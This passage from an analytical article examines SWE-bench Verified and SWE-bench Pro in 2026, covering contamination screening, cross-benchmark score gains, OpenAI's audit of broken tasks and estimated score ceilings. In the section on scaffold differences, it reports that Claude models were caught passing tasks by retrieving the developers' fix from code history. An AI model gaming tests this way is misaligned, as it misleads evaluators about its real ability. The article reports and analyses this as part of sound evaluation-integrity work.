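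The auditor's probabilities are hard to interpret. Using values read from Anthropic's chart, *How good is Mythos?* reports a median of 35% for SWE-bench Verified and 42% for SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark designed to reduce contamination. Either Mythos Preview had seen more of SWE-bench Pro than expected, or the estimates are unreliable. The chart also implies a score of 84.8% on SWE-bench Pro, while Anthropic's results table lists 77.8%.

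### The objection to the screening

*How good is Mythos?* summarizes K. Matthew Dupree's objection that an imperfect detector could make a model seem more capable even if all of its gains came from memory. Dupree wrote a short simulation to demonstrate this, available online in kmdupr33's *anthropic-error*.

The simulation has 500 tasks. The older model passes about 400, and the newer one passes the same 400 plus about 50 more that it has memorized. The program gives each task a random memorization probability and raises it for the 50 memorized tasks. It then removes suspect tasks at various thresholds and plots both models' scores. The newer model keeps nearly all of its ten-point lead.

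But the simulation produces this result because it differs from Anthropic's method. It filters each model's tasks by that model's own probabilities, so it removes the memorized tasks from the newer model's results but leaves many of them in the older model's, where they count as failures. Even a perfect detector would fail this test, because removing all 50 memorized tasks from the newer model's results would raise its score to 400/450, or 88.9%, while the older model would still score 400/500, or 80%.

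Anthropic removed the same tasks for every model. With a perfect detector, both models would then score 400/450 and the lead would vanish. Using the simulation's own imperfect detector, the average results under the two rules are:

| Threshold | Lead if each model is filtered separately | Lead if the same tasks are removed for both |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.7 | 9.4 points | 4.5 points |
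| 0.5 | 9.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.3 | 9.0 points | 0.9 points |

Anthropic's rule would have given a clear warning in the simulated case, where the lead falls by more than half at 0.7, compared with at most 27% in Anthropic's real data.

Dupree's general point still holds, because the simulated detector may be better than the real one. To see how much this matters, suppose Mythos Preview solved everything Opus 4.6 did plus 65 more tasks, the screen removed 60 tasks (12%), and the lead on SWE-bench Verified fell by the full 3.5 points. The lead would then be 9.6% of the remaining 440 tasks, or 42 tasks, so the screen would have removed 23 of the 65 extra successes.

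If all 23 were memorized and the detector missed none, 42 extra successes need another explanation. If it caught only some of the memorized tasks, the true number is higher:

| Share of memorized fixes the detector catches | Extra successes from memory | Extra successes left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23 | 42 |
| 75% | 31 | 34 |
| 50% | 46 | 19 |
| 35% | 65 | 0 |

Memorization could therefore explain the whole jump only if the detector missed almost two-thirds of the memorized fixes. This is possible, because a model might have memorized one required function name, or a second bug that the tests cover, and written everything else itself, producing a patch that doesn't look copied. But some of the 23 may be independent solutions that happened to resemble the original, and memorization would then explain less than the table suggests.

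Anthropic did not publish the detector's hit rate. It could estimate the rate by training a model on some of the gold patches and counting how many of them the detector flags. Wu and colleagues checked their contamination test in a similar way.

Fable 5's 95% score has even less support, because Anthropic did not report a new screening with it and referred readers to the one for Mythos Preview.

### Gains on other coding tests

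If memory of SWE-bench Verified had caused most of the jump, Mythos Preview should have improved much less on other tests. It didn't, according to Anthropic's figures:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | +1.30 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | +1.12 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 87.3% | +0.67 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 27.1% | 59.0% | +1.35 |
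| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.4% | 82.0% | +0.88 |

The gain on Verified is near the top of the range but not exceptional. All four SWE-bench variants use public projects, so memorization could have raised several of those scores at once. Terminal-Bench is more independent because it consists of command-line tasks rather than old bug fixes, and the gain there was still large. Outside programming, Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 US Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. That competition took place after Mythos Preview's training data ended, so the model can't have memorized the solutions.

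This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was a much stronger model than Opus 4.6, but it doesn't show that skill alone accounts for the full 13.1-point gain on Verified. If the log-odds on Verified had risen by only 0.88, as on Terminal-Bench, the score would have been 91%. The other three points might come from memorization, or from differences in how the two benchmarks' tasks are spread by difficulty. Verified has many tasks of similar length, so a given improvement in ability can raise its score faster.

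Outside organisations could test Fable 5 because it was generally available. Mercor ran it on APEX-SWE, which tests how well models connect software systems and diagnose faults in them. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports the largest jump between consecutive leading models in the benchmark's history. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports a smaller gain. The table combines these results with figures from Anthropic, including those for FrontierCode, a set of 150 tasks that the coding company Cognition created with open-source maintainers.

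| Test | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88.6% | 95.0% | +0.89 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2% | 80.0% | +0.58 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.7% | 84.3% | +0.12 |
| FrontierCode, Diamond subset | 14.5% | 30.2% | +0.94 |
| FrontierCode, Main subset | 37.3% | 48.8% | +0.47 |
| APEX-SWE | 45.3% | 65.5% | +0.83 |
| Senior SWE-Bench, basic solve rate | 39.8% | 46.5% | +0.27 |

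Fable 5 improved on every test, but by very different amounts. Its safeguards lowered its Terminal-Bench score, with Opus 4.8 taking over in 20.9% of attempts. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, scored 88.0% on that test, a gain of 0.43. Fable 5's gain on Verified is again near the top of the range, but it is imprecise because so few tasks remain unsolved. Five more failures would have reduced it from 0.89 to 0.70.

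Despite its high Verified score, Fable 5 also didn't lead on every measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached only 82.6% in Vals AI's runs on SWE-bench Verified, but its basic solve rate on Senior SWE-Bench was 56.8%, ten points higher than Fable 5's. Fable 5 led only on the stricter "tasteful" rate, which also judges the design of the code, with 29.1% against GPT-5.5's 15.9%.

### Who still reported the score

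By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was the only one of the three leading American developers publishing new scores above 90%. Its comparison tables had no Verified score for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, and Google's entry was still Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80.6% from February. Alibaba reported 80.4% for Qwen 3.7 Max in May.

SWE-bench Verified could no longer rank Anthropic's best models. Opus 5 scored 96.0% in July, half a point above Mythos 5, although Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 5 scored 79.2% and Fable 5 scored 80%.

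In September, Anthropic left SWE-bench Verified out of its results for Fable 5.1. It still reported results on SWE-bench Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal, and Fable 5.1 scored 81.2% on Pro.

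## SWE-bench Pro: the recommended replacement and its withdrawal

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it advised other developers to report scores on SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that advice on 8 July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit found that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. By then the best score on the benchmark was 80.3%.

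### How Scale AI built the benchmark

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects, written in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The tasks come in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Projects | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source | Open to everyone |
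| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source | Kept private for later checks |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 bought from start-ups | Code private, scores published |

Almost all the scores that AI companies report are for the public set.

Scale AI made the tasks harder by leaving out small fixes. The average gold patch changes 107 lines in four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two changed lines. No project supplies more than about 100 tasks, so none dominates as Django does in Verified.

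To limit contamination, Scale AI chose open-source projects with "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect the legal risk to keep such code out of commercial training data. In its launch announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), Scale AI promised "code that models have not yet seen". That was plausible for the start-ups' private code, but web crawlers can download the public projects regardless of their licence.

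Scale AI also tried to prevent the problem of narrow tests. Its writers expanded each task's description, added a list of requirements and named any new functions that the tests call. In one task, the model has to add Google Books as a source for Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue. The writers specified that the model must write a function called stage_from_google_books, and that the program should skip a book if Google returns more than one match. A similar list for the pylint task in Verified would have included get_annotation.

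To test how much the extra text mattered, Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and function names. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%, so roughly two-thirds of the successes depended on the additions. Some of the removed text explains what to build, so names that nobody could guess don't account for the whole loss. Still, the drop shows how badly a model can do when it gets a short description and has to pass tests written for someone else's solution.

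OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro mainly because it seemed less contaminated than Verified. OpenAI ran its contamination probe on both benchmarks and reported that cases were "significantly rarer and less egregious" on Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete gold patch from memory.

### The same models score 15 to 27 points lower

The table compares the two benchmarks using figures from OpenAI for its own models and from Anthropic for most of the others. The last column gives the gap in log-odds.

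| Model | Verified | Pro | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 50.8% | 25.5 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 55.6% | 24.4 | 1.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% | 26.4 | 1.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% | 27.4 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 19.4 | 1.24 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% | 16.1 | 1.48 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% | 15.2 | 1.65 |

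Pro's tasks are longer, and length alone can lower a score by 24 points, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-5.2 had memorized 24% of Verified. The EPAM entry that Wu and colleagues examined solved 76.8% of Verified, but only eight (47%) of the 17 one-to-four-hour tasks whose fixes the model had probably seen in training. Its score was about 30 points lower on those tasks with no less exposure to the fixes, though 17 tasks is a small sample.

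The gap also shrinks as models improve. If it reflected memorization, Mythos 5 would have memorized a smaller share of Verified than GPT-5.2 had, and nothing suggests that. In log-odds, the gap stays between 1.1 and 1.3 for the first five models, as it would if Pro were harder by a fixed amount. It widens for the two Mythos models, which may have memorized more of Verified, or broken tasks in Pro may have begun to limit their scores.

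Scores on the commercial set should be a better guide to contamination, because the code was never public. GPT-5 scored 15.7% on the commercial tasks and 25.9% on the public ones, while Opus 4.1 scored 17.8% and 22.7%. But start-ups' business software also differs from open-source projects in other ways, and Deng and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of such code.

### From 23.3% to 80.3%

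OpenAI noted that the leading models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public tasks in eight months. The two scores come from very different runs. Deng and colleagues got the 23.3% from GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, stopping it after 50 turns or $2 per task. Anthropic got the 80.3% from Mythos 5 at maximum effort, averaged over five runs.

In the paper's main results, GPT-5 scored 41.8% with high effort and no stated cost limit. So 18.5 points of the 57-point rise, about a third, could be gained without a new model.

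From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5, progress in log-odds was no faster on Pro than on Verified. The score rose from 43.6% to 80.3% on Pro, a gain of 1.66 in log-odds, and from 77.2% to 95.5% on Verified, a gain of 1.84. Pro's percentage score had more room to rise because it started near the middle of the scale.

Companies' scores on Pro are as hard to compare as their scores on Verified. OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4, four points above Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.6. When the Center for AI Safety ran both models in the same scaffold, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%. In *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, the blogger ddxgz criticizes Claude Opus 4.7's 64.3% because Anthropic flagged some tasks as possibly memorized but did not say which ones, or what the model would have scored without them.

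Some set-ups also let models find the developers' fix in the code history, as some copies of the Verified tasks once did. The Center for AI Safety hid the history and blocked access to GitHub in its own runs. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, the data company Datacurve caught Claude models passing tasks this way. How this affects a published score depends on whether the tester had blocked access to the fix.

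The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that, for this reason, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, in its index of coding agents in mid-June. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, rose from 65 to 76 points in the index and overtook Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis has since dropped DeepSWE too, and its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists neither benchmark among the three components of version 2.1.

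### The audit of July 2026

OpenAI began its audit of SWE-bench Pro by running an automated filter over each task's description and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which then went through two separate reviews.

In one review, AI agents built on Codex investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and explore the project, which helped them tell whether a detail was really missing or a programmer could work it out from the surrounding code. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision. The review classified 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken.

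In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the gold patch before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four groups. Three are the narrow, wide and weak tests also found in Verified, under new names. The fourth is misleading task descriptions. In one Open Library task, the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the description fails.

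This audit was better designed than the one in February. Its filter covered the whole public set and also checked for weak tests, whereas the earlier audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed. But the new audit again had no comparison group. The reviewers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, and OpenAI reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task. The audit therefore can't show how many faults the filter missed in the other 445 tasks.

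OpenAI had something to gain from the withdrawal. GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on Pro, more than 20 points behind Anthropic's best models, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the day after it published the audit, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. But outsiders had found the same kinds of fault months earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of 100 random tasks with help from Claude. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one. In a task from the program flipt, a test checks whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, and accepts only "false", although the correct answer is "true". A commenter who had audited the full set put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

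### Why 30% broken doesn't mean a ceiling of 70%

A model could honestly score above 70% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because "broken" includes tasks that are too easy to pass. The NodeBB task, for example, would accept a patch that still requires an email address. Weak tests like these don't lower the maximum possible score. OpenAI did not claim a 70% limit, and its own figures are inconsistent with one.

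The agents' review gave weak tests as the fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers most often chose that fault for 9.4%. Setting those tasks aside gives a better estimate of the ceiling:

| | Agents and researcher | Five engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Weak tests | About 30 | About 69 |
| Other faults | About 170 | About 180 |
| Ceiling if tasks with other faults are impossible | 76.7% | 75.4% |

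The two reviews' counts differ by 49 tasks, but 39 of those concern weak tests. The reviews nearly agree on how many tasks have tests that might reject a correct solution.

Mythos 5's 80.3% is about 587 solved tasks, which is also above this ceiling. Even if all 144 of its failures were on the tasks with other faults, it passed at least 26 of those tasks if there are 170, or 36 if there are 180. So either some of these tasks were possible, or the model had help from memory or the code history. Some tasks also have more than one fault, which makes the ceiling even less certain.

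Weak tests may be much more common than either review found. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which generates extra tests to expose wrong patches, strengthened the tests for 64.7% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it tried, about the same rate as on Verified. It also found that one in five SWE-bench patches counted as correct was wrong. A score of 80.3% can therefore include many incomplete fixes and miss correct ones.

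### What this adds to the case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Pro supports OpenAI's view that tests taken from real projects are often unfair. Scale AI knew that tests could be too narrow and paid people to write down the missing details, yet about a quarter of the tasks still seem to have faults that can block a correct solution. The February audit implied a rate of 16.4% for Verified, although it covered fewer tasks. OpenAI no longer recommends any existing benchmark as a replacement and wants experienced developers to write tasks from scratch.

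Pro's scores are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation of the plateau. OpenAI's scores on Pro rose two points, from 55.6% with GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to 57.7% with GPT-5.4. In April, Mythos Preview scored 77.8%. The best scores on Pro and Verified thus both barely moved that winter, then rose with Mythos Preview. Broken tasks can't have kept Pro scores near 56%, since the ceiling was some 20 points higher. The simplest explanation is that the leading public models improved slowly that winter and Mythos Preview was much stronger.

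Scores on Pro did rise somewhat, however. The Center for AI Safety scored Opus 4.6 about five points above Opus 4.5 on Pro, while Anthropic's figures for Verified showed no gain between the two. Broken tasks may therefore have hidden some progress on Verified, even if they didn't cause the whole plateau.

None of this shows how much memorization contributed to the scores on either benchmark. Scale AI could find out more, because it kept the 858 held-out tasks private to check for overfitting. If new models did much better on the public tasks than on held-out tasks of similar difficulty, the likely reason would be exposure to the published benchmark. The held-out projects are open source, so measuring how much models gain from having seen the underlying code would require the start-ups' private tasks as well.
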